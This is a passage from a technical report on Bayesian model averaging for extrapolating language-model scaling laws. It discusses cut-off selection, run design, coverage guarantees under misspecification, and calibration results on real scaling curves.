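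A near-optimal set contains every curve whose fitting error is below some threshold. It produces a band around the forecast, as a credible interval does, but it is not a credible interval because it doesn't assign probabilities to the curves. In the tests on real runs, the threshold was whatever error the optimizer reached, so a perfect optimizer would have shrunk the set to the best fit alone, however noisy the runs were.

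A fixed percentage doesn't solve this, because its meaning depends on the number of runs. If the fitting error is the average squared error and the noise is normal, a fit with an error 1% above the minimum has a log likelihood about n/200 below the best, where n is the number of runs. With 100 runs, that difference is 0.5, which corresponds to roughly a 68% interval, while with ten runs it corresponds to about a 25% interval. A fit with an error 180% above the minimum on 81 runs would have a log likelihood more than 40 below the best, and a posterior would give it practically no weight.

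The set can also be too narrow, because it covers only one functional form and leaves out the noise of the target run. Mlodozeniec and Frei also point out that each measured loss comes from a single seed, and that a different seed could change both the best fit and the set around it.

A Bayesian forecaster can still use the extreme curves as a check. If they fit about as well as the best curve and the prior allows them, but the posterior samples contain nothing similar, the sampler has probably missed part of the posterior. A point forecast can be good even when the set is wide. Delphi is one of the four sets, and Marin's point forecast for its largest run was very accurate.

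### How the range decides which form wins

The marginal likelihood is higher for forms that fit the runs in the data better. A run's influence depends on its noise, not on its distance from the target scale. This is correct if one of the forms is true at all scales. If every form is only approximate, the model weights depend on the scales at which the forecaster put the most runs.

Suppose a forecaster has 100 small runs and three large ones. Form A fits the small runs exactly but misses each large run by two noise standard deviations. Form B fits the large runs exactly but misses each small run by 0.4 standard deviations. The small runs favor A by 100 × ½ × 0.4² = 8 in log likelihood, and the large runs favor B by 3 × ½ × 2² = 6. With equal priors and equal penalties for flexibility, A gets 88% of the weight, although B fits better near the target. Training another 100 small runs would raise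 A's weight to more than 99.9%.

*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (Rovai, 2026) gives a toy example of this dependence on range from outside machine learning. It tracks how many algebraic rules a simple program has discovered over time and compares a power law, a stretched exponential and a power law that levels off. The comparison uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores the best fit and adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter. The power law that levels off had the best AIC on four of five long trajectories using the first 30 steps, on one using 50, on three using 100 and on all five using 200 or more.

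The model that scored best within the fitted range was also a poor guide to the forecast. When Rovai fitted the first 100 steps and predicted the next 400, the plain power law had the smaller error on all five trajectories, by factors of about 2 to 22. He suggests that growth had not yet leveled off, so the fits put the plateau too early. All five trajectories share one setup, and AIC is not a marginal likelihood, so the example only illustrates the mechanism. But a loss floor fitted to small runs can fail in the same way.

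### More runs in the worked example

More runs of the same kind narrow the interval but leave it no less vulnerable to this problem. In the worked example, which extrapolates from runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs to a target at 10^26, the floor had a posterior mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

Suppose four times as many runs halve the standard deviation to 0.2 and leave the mean unchanged. A floor of zero is then 4.5 standard deviations from the mean instead of 2.25. The posterior density there drops to 0.00008, and dividing by the prior density of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.00016.

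| | Standard deviation 0.4 | Standard deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the pure power law | 0.14 | 0.00016 |
| 95% interval at the target | 1.43 to 1.92 | 1.54 to 1.77 |

The interval is less than half as wide and no longer includes 1.43, the pure power law's forecast. The extra data should have this effect if the form with a floor is true and the runs are clean.

But a small tuning error can now leave the outcome well outside the interval. Suppose the new runs are all at 10^19 FLOPs, where floors of 0 and 0.9 give losses only 0.008 nats apart. If the pure power law is true and the forecaster happens to tune these runs 0.008 nats better than the others, the fit will give a floor of 0.9. The interval will then be 1.54 to 1.77, but the outcome will be 1.43. Repeating the runs with new seeds will not reveal the error, because the repeats will share the same tuning.

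### Dropping or down-weighting the smallest runs

Including the smallest runs widens the range of the data, which helps to determine the floor, but these runs are the hardest to tune and the most likely to follow a different curve. For example, a run still partly on the early plateau that Zhao and Ren describe will distort the fit.

The simplest response is to drop the smallest runs. Lourie and colleagues dropped the two shortest of eight training lengths at each model size, which noticeably improved predictions for larger models. However, dropping runs also shortens the range of the data and widens the forecast's interval. In the table of three-run designs, replacing runs at 10^17 and 10^19 with runs at 10^19 and 10^20 raises the forecast's standard deviation from 2.8 to 7.0 times the noise.

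If moving the cut-off shifts the forecast by 0.05 nats, an interval computed from a single cut-off leaves out that uncertainty. A forecaster who picks the cut-off after seeing the forecasts can get almost any forecast within that 0.05-nat range.

Down-weighting keeps every run but gives the small ones less weight. One way to do this is to add an error term shared by all runs at the same scale, with a standard deviation that increases toward the smallest runs. Suppose the noise of each run has a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, and the shared error at the smallest scale has one of about 0.01. A hundred runs at that scale then give an estimate of the curve there with a standard error of about 0.01, compared with 0.0005 if their errors were independent. Together they provide as much information about the curve as a quarter of one run without a shared error.

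This approach suits Bayesian model averaging because every functional form is still fitted to the same data, so the marginal likelihoods remain comparable. It also keeps low-compute runs from outweighing high-compute ones just because there are more of them. Its weakness is that the forecaster has to choose the size of the shared error, since it cannot be estimated from the runs at one scale.

### Averaging over cut-offs

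The third option is to fit the curve with several different cut-offs and average the forecasts. The weights are hard to choose because marginal likelihoods for different sets of runs are not comparable.

Suppose a forecaster drops ten runs that fit well, each with noise of 0.005 nats. A typical run has a probability density of about 48 per nat, so dropping all ten makes the marginal likelihood about 10^17 times smaller. If the forecaster measures loss in thousandths of a nat instead, the density is 0.048 per unit, and dropping the same runs makes the marginal likelihood about 10^13 times larger. Changing the units would therefore reverse the preferred cut-off.

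Physicists have the same problem in lattice field theory, which simulates quantum fields on a grid of points in space and time. Their formulas are simple only at large time separations, so they have to decide how many early points to discard. Jay and Neil (2020), in *Bayesian model averaging for analysis of lattice field theory results*, solve this by treating each cut-off as a different model of all the data. The usual formula describes the points they keep, and a "perfect" model with one free parameter per point describes the rest without error. Every cut-off then faces the same data, and its weight is

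weight ∝ exp[−½ (χ² + 2k + 2N_cut)]

Here χ² is the sum of squared misfits of the kept points, divided by the noise variance, plus a term for the priors on the parameters. k is the number of parameters in the formula, and N_cut is the number of discarded points. Each discarded point adds 2 to the AIC because it adds a parameter, and the AIC increases by 2 per parameter.

If the scaling-law form is correct, a typical kept run adds about 1 to χ², less than the penalty of 2 for discarding it. Discarding a group of runs lowers the sum of χ² and penalties only if the runs deviate from the curve by more than about 1.4 noise standard deviations on average.

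*Model averaging approaches to data subset selection* (Neil and Sitison, 2023) compares this penalty with a smaller one that adds only 1 per discarded point. With the smaller penalty, dropping a run that fits as well as expected leaves the score unchanged on average. The paper shows that, with enough data, the smaller penalty never ranks the full data set above a subset, even when one formula describes all the points. The resulting intervals are wider but no less biased.

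The next table applies both penalties to an invented set of 40 scaling runs and one functional form. The forecast column gives each fit's mean and standard deviation.

| Smallest runs dropped | χ² of the rest | Forecast (nats) | Weight, penalty of 2 | Weight, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 2.46 ± 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 38 | 2.50 ± 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 30 | 2.52 ± 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
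| 20 | 18 | 2.50 ± 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.69 |

The combined forecast has a standard deviation of 0.028 at a penalty of 2 and 0.069 at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 1, most of the weight goes to the fit that discards half the runs.

Jay and Neil's method transfers to scaling laws with some caveats. Its weights come from AIC, so they differ from the marginal-likelihood weights in the rest of the procedure. Its penalty also assumes that the functional form is correct for the kept runs. Lattice physicists know from theory that the unwanted terms decay at large separations, but no comparable theory guarantees that a scaling law becomes exact once the smallest runs are dropped. The simplest version also assumes that the kept and discarded data are independent, so it should count runs rather than checkpoints.

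Each cut-off applied to a form also creates another model, so a form fitted with more cut-offs would get more prior probability. *Methods for Bayesian model averaging* (Neil, 2023) recommends splitting the prior probability among similar models, which is also the remedy for near-duplicate forms.

A forecaster who wants true marginal likelihoods can give each discarded run its own free loss level, with an explicit prior. Bartlett's effect then returns, so a wider prior makes dropping a run harder to justify. With a noise of 0.005 nats and a flat prior one nat wide, dropping a run raises the marginal likelihood only if the run misses the curve by more than about 3 standard deviations. With a prior a tenth as wide, the threshold is about 2 standard deviations. For most scaling fits, down-weighting runs is easier to defend, and a few cut-offs weighted by Jay and Neil's formula make a useful comparison.

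### Choosing the next run

If the forecaster has compute left, the best next run is the one that tells the most about the target for its cost. Li and colleagues turn this into a step-by-step procedure. They approximate the posterior for a law by several normal distributions, one around each distinct good fit. The variance of the forecast then splits into uncertainty within each fit and disagreement between fits. For every affordable run, they calculate how much both parts would shrink on average once its loss is known, and score the run as

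score = expected reduction in forecast variance / cost^0.4

They do the training run with the highest score, refit the scaling law and repeat. A run scores well when its loss is still uncertain and correlated with the loss at the target, or when the competing fits predict different losses for it.

Li and colleagues tested this method of choosing runs on 65 scaling laws, treating existing runs as if they had not yet been trained. The method beat random selection, always choosing the run that needed the least compute, and two classical design methods. It often came close to the accuracy of fitting all the runs while using about 10% of their compute. The same score for choosing runs could work for model averaging if it added disagreement between functional forms to disagreement between fits.

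Lourie and colleagues instead derive a fixed plan that divides a compute budget across model sizes before training starts, though they have not yet tried it. When a run at each size takes more than twice the compute of a run at the size below, the largest size gets fewer runs than the second-largest but more total compute. For four evenly spaced sizes and a target one step beyond them, the plan gives no runs to the second-smallest size. This follows from the straight-line weights, but skipping that size is risky when the floor is unknown, because intermediate runs show how much the curve bends.

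Both methods are designed to reduce the error or variance calculated under the assumed law. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of point forecasts, so their results do not show whether intervals built from the selected runs achieve their stated coverage. If none of the candidate forms has a late change of slope, the procedure will not choose runs to detect one.

The exponent on compute affects whether the score favors small or large training runs. In the worked example, with a noise of 0.01 nats, a run at 10^19 FLOPs shifts the log odds between floors of 0 and 0.9 by 0.3 on average. A run at 10^22 FLOPs shifts them by 12, because the two curves are 0.048 nats apart there. A thousand of the smaller runs use as much compute as the larger one and would shift the log odds by about 300 if their errors were independent, so a score that divided by compute would favor the smaller runs. Dividing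 by compute to the power 0.4 instead reduces the penalty for the larger run from 1,000-fold to 16-fold.

Shared errors are a good reason to prefer the large run. A tuning error of 0.008 nats is as big as the gap between the curves at 10^19, but only a sixth of the gap at 10^22. The large run also cuts the extrapolation ratio from a million to 10,000, unless the forecaster holds that run back as a test.

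## When coverage is guaranteed, and tests where the truth is known

Bayesian model averaging has one exact coverage guarantee. At any extrapolation ratio, its credible intervals achieve their stated coverage on average over problems that follow the forecaster's assumptions. The guarantee's value for a frontier forecast therefore depends on how well those assumptions describe real scaling curves.

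### The average-coverage theorem

Suppose a computer draws a functional form at random from the forecaster's prior probabilities, then draws the form's parameters from their prior. It generates the small-run losses y and the target loss L* from the assumed likelihood. The forecaster sees only y and computes a 95% interval, C(y), from the model average. Over many repetitions, the interval contains L* exactly 95% of the time.

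The proof is short. Among repetitions with the same y, the target losses follow the conditional distribution p(L* | y). Bayesian model averaging computes this distribution, and C(y) holds 95% of its probability, so

P(L* in C(y) | y) = 0.95 for every y

Averaging over y gives

P(L* in C(y)) = ∫ P(L* in C(y) | y) p(y) dy = 0.95

*Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for a model's parameters. *Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) illustrates the version for a fixed y by simulating coins whose chance of heads comes from an average of two models. Among coins that give the same number of heads, the 95% intervals contain the true chance at least 95% of the time. The paper stresses that this holds only if the prior matches the process that generates the data.

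Intervals with correct average coverage can still fail in particular cases, even when every assumption holds. Suppose the forecaster gives a 4% prior probability to a late change of slope that would put the loss far below every other forecast. The small runs contain no information about this change, so its probability stays at 4%. A 90% interval that leaves out 5% of the probability at each end excludes all of that 4%, so it always misses the outcome when the slope changes.

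The same happens with a continuous parameter. In Cai and colleagues' simplest example, a parameter has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each measurement has noise with standard deviation 1. With one measurement, a 90% interval has 98% coverage if the true value is 0. Coverage is 91% if the true value is one prior standard deviation from the center, 63% at two and 25% at three. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that a simulation with a true value near the center of the prior tends to show coverage above the stated level. A test that uses only typical scaling curves would have this flaw.

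### Average coverage and fixed cases in a simulation

In *Model averaging for robust extrapolation in evidence synthesis*, Röver, Wandel and Friede (2018) measured both kinds of coverage. Their method extrapolates a treatment's effect from one group of patients to another, such as from adolescents to children. It averages a model in which both groups have the same effect with one in which the effects are unrelated. In the main version, each model has a prior probability of one half.

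Röver and colleagues drew the true effects from this prior 10,000 times. The 95% intervals contained the true effect in 94.96% of cases with ten source trials and three target trials, and in 95.08% with three of each. Both rates are within simulation error of 95%.

They also ran simulations with fixed true effects. The source effect was always 0.25 on a logarithmic scale, and the target effect was either 0.25 or 1.0. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals with ten source trials and three target trials.

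| Prior probability of a shared effect | Coverage if the effects are the same | Coverage if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.1% | 10.8% |
| 75% | 98.8% | 76.4% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 89.5% |
| 25% | 99.6% | 95.4% |
| 0% | 98.7% | 98.7% |

With equal prior probabilities, coverage fell further, to 81.9%, when the target trials also varied more among themselves. But averaging helped when the effects were the same, making the average interval a third narrower than one from the target trials alone.

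Coverage was low for a target effect of 1.0 because three small trials often provide too little data to distinguish it from 0.25. About 71% of the unrelated effects drawn from the vague prior are further from 0.25 than 1.0 is, so the difference is easier to detect. Those cases help bring average coverage back to 95%.

When the effects differed, coverage was 95.2% with three source trials but lower with ten, because the extra trials narrowed the shared-effect forecast around a value that was wrong for the target. Extra small runs narrow a scaling forecast around the wrong curve in much the same way. Röver and colleagues had three trials from the target group to correct the weights, whereas a frontier forecaster has no runs at the target scale.

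### What the guarantee requires

The table compares the theorem's conditions with a typical scaling forecast.

| Condition | Scaling forecasts |
|---|---|
| The true form is in the set | Almost certainly false, since every form is an approximation |
| The true parameters are a random draw from the prior | Unknown, because forecasters set most priors by hand or from a few earlier model families |
| The likelihood describes the errors correctly | Doubtful, because runs share tuning errors and nobody has measured the noise at the target |
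| The target run follows the same curve as the small runs | False if the developer changes the recipe or tunes the large run differently |
| The computation is exact | Achievable for short formulas, harder for long ones |

Coverage can fall far below the stated level if any one condition fails. Cai and colleagues deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow to test their correction method. If an approximation made a scaling forecast's posterior that narrow, a 95% interval would have about 49% coverage even with the right forms and priors. Better computation can fix that error, but not one caused by leaving the right form out of the average.

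A forecaster also cannot restore the guarantee by simulating new data from the fitted curve. Cai and colleagues show that exact intervals are generally not calibrated when the simulated truths come from the posterior instead of the prior. Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, note that coverage of a fixed truth generally requires a correctly specified model. They use conformal methods, discussed in a later section, which instead require past and future errors to behave alike. There is little reason to expect this when extrapolating to a much larger scale.

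### Why data alone cannot justify an extrapolation

In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024), Pfister and Bühlmann explain that extrapolation requires some assumption, because even unlimited data over one range do not determine a function outside it. Fitting a parametric form, such as a power law, means assuming that one formula holds everywhere. Pfister and Bühlmann propose a weaker assumption, that a chosen derivative of the function is no more extreme outside the range of the data than inside it.

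Even this assumption fails for an ordinary scaling law. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact loss between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOPs on the made-up curve, which has a floor of 2 nats and an exponent of 0.10. In that range, the loss falls by 0.18 to 0.29 nats per tenfold increase in compute. If the slope stayed within those limits, the loss at 10^23 FLOPs would be between 2.21 and 2.43. The true loss is 2.50, because the curve keeps flattening.

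Limiting the second derivative instead gives a range of 2.51 to 2.56, which also misses the true value. Limits on higher derivatives give ranges that miss by less, but those derivatives cannot be measured accurately from noisy runs. The extrapolation therefore has to rely on the assumed functional form where the data lack information, and if that form is wrong, the interval's stated probability is wrong too.

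*Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (2022) found a related failure in simulations of BART, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Two standard procedures set the width of a prediction interval from errors on held-out points. Their 90% intervals performed competitively inside the range of the data but failed outside it, because errors inside the range do not show how large errors outside it will be. Adding a Gaussian process to model the function beyond the data substantially improved coverage there, because the extra assumption suited the simulated functions.

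### When every form is wrong

In a misspecified set, the weights concentrate on the form with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the average log likelihood per run that a form loses by being wrong. If the noise is normal and its size is known, form k has the divergence

h_k = m_k² / 2

Here m_k is the typical gap (the root mean square) between the truth and the form's best curve, in noise standard deviations, over the scales of the small runs. *A Bayesian Multiple Testing Paradigm for Model Selection in Inverse Regression Problems* (2020) proves that, for n runs,

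(1/n) log [p(y | M_j) / p(y | M_k)] → h_k − h_j

The odds therefore grow exponentially with the number of runs. If one form misses by 0.3 noise standard deviations and another by 0.5, the odds after 100 runs are typically about 3,000 to 1 in favor of the first. *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors* (2017) proves a similar result that also covers dependent data.

The target does not appear anywhere in this formula, so, as in the previous section's example, another form may be closer there.

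The parameter estimates of the winning form also converge with more runs, so the interval shrinks until it reflects only the noise of a single run. If the form's forecast is then off by one standard deviation of that noise, a 90% interval has 74% coverage. Coverage is 36% for an error of two standard deviations and 9% for three. If the noise is 0.005 nats and the loss is 2.5 nats, an error of two standard deviations is only 0.4% of the loss.

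### Overconfident weights

The weights can also be unstable. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) proves that if two forms are equally far from the truth, one gets nearly all the weight once there is enough data, and which one is random. Weights of one half each would be reasonable instead.

This happens because the log odds behave like a random walk. Each run moves them up or down by an amount that averages zero, and after n runs their standard deviation is proportional to √n. If the two best curves differ by half a noise standard deviation, the log odds have a standard deviation of 5 after 100 runs. The chance that the odds exceed 20 to 1 for one form or the other is then 55%, and it rises to 95% after 10,000 runs. If the two forms make different forecasts and only one is close to the outcome, a narrow interval will surround the wrong forecast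 about half the time.

A small real advantage takes many runs to show reliably. Suppose one form gains an average of 0.05 in log likelihood per run over the other, with the same gap between the curves. After 100 runs, the worse form still has a 16% chance of getting more weight than the better one, and a 5% chance of getting more than 20 times as much. It takes about 900 runs to reduce that 16% chance to 0.1%.

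Oelrich and colleagues derive how much the log odds vary from one data set to another when the forms are linear regressions with a known noise level:

variance = r × D + r² × U / 2

D is the sum of squared gaps between the two best curves at the measured points, divided by the assumed noise variance. U counts the flexibility that the two forms do not share, and r is the true noise variance divided by the assumed one. If the assumed noise standard deviation is half the true one, r and D are each four times as large as they would be with the correct value, and so is the standard deviation of the log odds.

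Oelrich and colleagues conclude that a small set of very different models is especially prone to overconfidence. This is compatible with the earlier advice to include distinct families of scaling laws, because D depends only on differences at the measured points. Two forms that agree on the small runs and diverge at the target do not increase it. Comparisons are unstable when the forms already disagree within the fitting range, and adding a flexible form that covers the values between them can help.

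Real data show the same instability. Oelrich and colleagues re-examined nine versions of a well-known macroeconomic model, one of which had a posterior probability of 99%. They then resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resamples, a single version had a probability above 99%, but the winner varied among five versions.

Huggins and Miller propose BayesBag, which averages the weights over about 100 resampled data sets. For two equally good forms and suitably small resamples, the averaged weights approach one half each. The default resample size is n^0.95, or about 79 draws from 100 runs. BayesBag would make scaling-law weights less arbitrary, though it is slightly more cautious than necessary when one form is correct. But every resample comes from the same fitting range, so BayesBag cannot detect a form that fits well there and fails at the target.

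*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a more serious problem that affects some large sets of models. In its example, which has infinitely many parameters, the posterior keeps most of its weight on bad models no matter how much data is added, although which bad models get that weight keeps changing. A set of five or six scaling laws is much simpler, so overconfidence is the more likely problem.

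### A controlled test with polynomials

The closest controlled test of Bayesian model averaging for extrapolation comes from nuclear physics. Physicists often describe low-energy measurements with a polynomial and extend it to higher energies without knowing how many terms they need. Connell and colleagues reproduced this problem with two functions whose true values they knew:

g₁(x) = (½ + tan(πx/2))²

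g₂(x) = (1.3 / (1.3 + x))²

The function g₁ diverges at x = 1, while g₂ falls gently towards zero. No finite polynomial equals either function, so the set is misspecified in both cases.

Each data set had ten evenly spaced points between x = 0 and x = 1/π (about 0.32), with normal noise of 5%. Connell and colleagues fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 6, gave each degree the same prior probability and weighted the fits by marginal likelihood. They gave the coefficients normal priors centered on zero and averaged over the width of those priors. The targets were at 1.2 and 2 times the edge of the data.

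| | Edge of the data | 1.2 times the edge | 2 times the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 1.09 | 1.40 | 4.23 |
| g₂ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

To measure coverage, they generated one noisy validation point at the target, made 100 new data sets, and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained the point. They repeated this for 20 validation points and for seven interval levels from about 20% to 99%. That gives 2,000 comparisons per level for each model and target, but these comparisons use only 20 different validation points.

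**For the diverging function**, every polynomial and their average had too little coverage at both targets, with a larger shortfall at the farther one. All the polynomials predicted values that were too low, so no mixture of them could reach the truth. The average was somewhere in the middle of the individual polynomials. Even raising the degree to 100 did not produce a good extrapolation.

The prior contributed to this failure. It treats positive and negative coefficients as equally likely, but the coefficients in the series for g₁ are all positive, so g₁ is unusual under the prior as well as outside the set. The average-coverage theorem does not guarantee coverage in either case.

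**For the gentle function**, the straight line had the highest marginal likelihood, but its intervals were too narrow. A straight line fitted to noiseless values of g₂ predicts about 0.56 at the nearer target, where the true value is 0.60, and about 0.29 at the farther one, where it is 0.45. The degree-6 polynomial fitted the data most closely, but its intervals were too wide, especially at the farther target. The model average had better coverage than either. The degree-2 polynomial did best, with coverage close to the stated level throughout.

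A forecaster could not have known to choose degree 2, because neither the marginal likelihood nor the closeness of fit identified it. So averaging was a reasonable choice for g₂, and Connell and colleagues conclude that it usually beats picking a single polynomial. They also point out that the marginal likelihood assumes a model is equally applicable at the target.

The scoring made some intervals look worse than they were, because the intervals were for the underlying function but the validation points included 5% noise. For g₂ at the nearer target, that noise is about as large as the standard error of a fitted straight line, so a correct 95% interval for the function would contain the noisy point only a little over 80% of the time. At the farther target, where the standard error is larger, it would do so about 93% of the time, so noise cannot explain the worst failures.

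### The S-shaped pattern

For the gentle function, the average's intervals had too little coverage at low stated probabilities and too much at high ones. At the farther target, they contained every validation point once stated coverage reached about 80%. A plot of actual against stated coverage is therefore S-shaped, starting below the ideal diagonal and ending above it. Connell and colleagues found this pattern fairly common even when averaging was moderately successful.

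The pattern comes from mixing narrow forecasts with broad ones. The straight line had the most weight and the narrowest forecast, so it gave the mixture a sharp peak. A short interval around that peak has nearly the same coverage as the straight line's own overconfident interval. The higher-degree polynomials had less weight but very broad forecasts, and a 95% interval has to extend far into their tails.

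A simpler mixture gives the same result. Suppose outcomes scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A forecast gives 60% weight to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 and 40% to one with a standard deviation of 4, both centered on zero. Its 50% interval contains 37% of outcomes, its 80% interval 99%, and its 90% interval practically all. A forecaster who checked only the 90% interval would think the method cautious and miss that the central part of the forecast was too narrow.

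The outer intervals were wide because the high-degree polynomials kept some weight, and they kept it because coefficients that the data barely constrain carry little penalty. In a scaling forecast, a form with a late break can also widen the outer interval if a broad prior on the size of the break makes that form's forecast wide. The outer interval loses this extra width if the set has no such form or if other evidence rules out the whole family.

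### How far the result applies to scaling laws

A polynomial's natural scale is x itself, while a scaling law's is the logarithm of compute, so the extrapolation ratios of 1.2 and 2 are not directly comparable to the ratios of 300 to a million in this report's examples. A fairer comparison divides the distance beyond the data by the width of the data, measuring both on the model's natural scale.

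| Forecast | Distance beyond the data, in widths of the fitting range |
|---|---|
| Polynomials, nearer target | 0.2 |
| Polynomials, farther target | 1.0 |
| Runs spanning a factor of 100, target at 300 times the largest | 1.2 |
| Worked example, 10^18–10^20 FLOPs to 10^26 | 3.0 |

By this measure, a typical frontier forecast extrapolates slightly further than the harder polynomial test, and the worked example extrapolates three times as far. The comparison is approximate because extrapolating the same distance may be harder for some curves than for others.

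Scaling laws are easier to extrapolate in one respect, because a loss that never rises must stay between zero and its last measured value and so cannot diverge as g₁ does. A smooth loss curve that falls and flattens is much more like g₂, where averaging worked fairly well.

The log odds between two forms grow in proportion to the number of runs and in inverse proportion to the noise variance. Connell and colleagues had ten points with 5% noise. With 100 runs and 0.5% noise, the same percentage misfit would produce log odds 1,000 times as large. The mixture of narrow and broad forecasts that widened the outer intervals for g₂ would then usually reduce to one form's forecast, unless the forms were almost identical on the small runs.

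The failure on g₁ applies most directly to a change of slope beyond the small runs. In the made-up case, the floorless curve gives the lowest of the three forecasts at 10^23 FLOPs, 2.42. If the exponent doubles at 10^22 FLOPs, the actual loss is 2.40, below all three forecasts. A 90% interval that allows for run noise could still include 2.40, but only if the floorless curve has kept enough weight, and each additional run at 10^19 FLOPs tends to lower that weight because the curve fits poorly there.

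## How intervals have fared on real scaling curves

So far, the evidence from real scaling curves is indirect and comes from related methods. Literature searches have found no study that fits several functional forms to real small runs, weights them by marginal likelihood, and counts how often the combined interval contains the result of a larger run. Such a study would not require any new training, because public collections already contain hundreds of scaling curves. A researcher could hide the largest runs, compute the weights from the others, and count how often the interval contains the hidden results.

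### The closest test

Lee and colleagues compared forecasts from single functional forms with forecasts from a neural network trained on simulated curves. They believed theirs was the first Bayesian method for extrapolating scaling laws, and they tested it on 324 real curves from five collections.

| Collection | Curves | Outcome | Measure of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | Error rate | Training examples |
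| Language tasks | 20 | Scores for translation, next-word prediction and the BIG-Bench tasks | Training examples |
| nanoGPT | 24 | Loss | Model size |
| ColPret | 192 | Loss or perplexity | Tokens seen |
| Double descent | 16 | Error rate or loss | Model size or training examples |

The double-descent curves fall, rise and then fall again. None of the collections uses training compute as its measure of scale, and most use the amount of data. The nanoGPT curves vary model size, but each has only seven points. Forecasting on ColPret mostly means predicting the later part of a training run already under way, which is easier than predicting how a larger model will perform before anyone has started to train it.

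For the single-form forecasts, Lee and colleagues fitted five forms to each curve by Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling: the pure power law, the power law with a floor, the shifted form, the flat-start form and the broken power law. They used only 150 samples to match the network's speed, but using as many as 3,000 helped only slightly. They did not average the five forecasts, and they chose the number of breaks in the broken power law by validation instead of averaging over it.

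The network learned from 1.6 million simulated curves. Given the first part of each curve, it assigned probabilities to later values, and training raised the probability it gave to the values that followed. The simulator drew each falling segment from either the shifted or the flat-start form, sometimes joined several segments, and sometimes included a rising one.

In principle, this network performs Bayesian model averaging without computing any weights. Among simulated curves that begin like the observed one, each form appears in proportion to its posterior probability, so the best possible forecast is the model average. A real network only approximates that forecast, so a bad interval could come from the approximation or from real curves that differ from the simulated ones.

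### Why log likelihood does not measure coverage

The main measure of uncertainty in this test is the average log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast assigned to the actual outcome, where higher is better. The table combines the language and nanoGPT curves and includes the network that Adriaensen and colleagues trained on simulated learning curves.

| Forecast | Images | Language | ColPret | Double descent |
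|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 1.93 | 1.73 | 1.33 | −10.56 |
| Power law with a floor | 2.29 | 1.64 | 1.84 | −10.84 |
| Shifted | 2.57 | 1.72 | 1.80 | −2.78 |
| Flat start | 3.02 | 2.22 | 1.79 | −0.26 |
| Broken | 2.92 | 2.53 | 2.73 | 1.25 |
| Adriaensen network | 2.43 | 1.52 | 2.80 | 1.32 |
| Lee network | 3.33 | 2.77 | 2.79 | 2.57 |

The Lee network did best on three of the four groups and nearly tied for first on the fourth, ColPret. Among single forms, the flat-start form was best for images and the broken power law was best elsewhere, so committing to one form in advance would sometimes have been a bad choice.

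These scores do not measure how often the intervals contained the outcome, because log likelihood depends on the size of the errors as well as on how well the stated uncertainty matches them. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 0.010, and the forecaster states 0.010. The average log likelihood is 3.19, and the 90% intervals have 90% coverage. If a second forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 0.004 but the forecaster states 0.002, the average log likelihood is higher, at 3.30, even though the 90% intervals have only 59% coverage.

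### The calibration errors

Lee and colleagues also report a calibration error, which compares stated probabilities with actual frequencies. If p_j is a stated probability and q_j is the share of outcomes that fell within the corresponding range, the error over J levels is

calibration error = (1/J) Σ (p_j − q_j)²

The published values, which range from 0.038 to 0.267, look small because the formula squares the gaps. Their square roots give the typical gap in percentage points.

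| Forecast | Images | Language | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 38 | 48 | 37 | 41 |
| Power law with a floor | 30 | 44 | 33 | 49 |
| Shifted | 23 | 45 | 32 | 51 |
| Flat start | 20 | 40 | 34 | 44 |
| Broken | 28 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| Adriaensen network | 43 | 52 | 33 | 39 |
| Lee network | 23 | 34 | 25 | 29 |

These gaps are large. If the levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, intervals that never contained the outcome would have a typical gap of 58 points. The Lee network was the best calibrated on three of the four groups, but even its smallest gap was 23 points.

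A normal forecast with half the correct standard deviation has a typical gap of 23 points, and its 90% intervals have 59% coverage. With a third of the correct standard deviation, the gap is 33 points and the coverage is 42%. Forecasts that are two or three times too wide have the same gaps, but their 90% intervals contain nearly every outcome. The calibration error therefore shows that the stated probabilities were far off, but not whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide. Kuleshov and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2018, defined it with one-sided ranges, so a large gap can also come from forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.

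The two tables also confirm that log likelihood can be a poor guide to calibration. On ColPret, the two networks have almost the same log likelihood, but their typical gaps are 33 and 25 points. On images, the flat-start form has a lower log likelihood than the Lee network but a slightly smaller gap. The image comparison is uncertain because, across three repeated fits, the flat-start form's calibration error varied by more than its average.

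The effect of averaging the five forms would have depended on their weights. If the weights had concentrated on one form for each curve, as they tend to with many precise measurements, the average would have been about as badly calibrated as those forms alone. If several forms had kept substantial weight, their disagreement could have widened intervals that were too narrow. The published results do not show which would have happened. Better priors might also have improved the single-form intervals.

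### Surprises outside the network's intervals

The simulated curves never change slope once the observed part ends in a fall, so the network never learned to predict a break or a rise after only a first falling segment. In one double-descent example with an early cut-off, the network was given only the first fall and missed the rise that followed. Lee and colleagues describe this as the one failure among the cases they illustrate and argue that nobody could have inferred the rise from the data. They may be right, but an interval used for a real decision still has to allow for such events if they happen often enough. When the observed part already included some of the rise, the network correctly predicted that the curve would turn down again, while the fitted broken power law predicted that it would rise forever.

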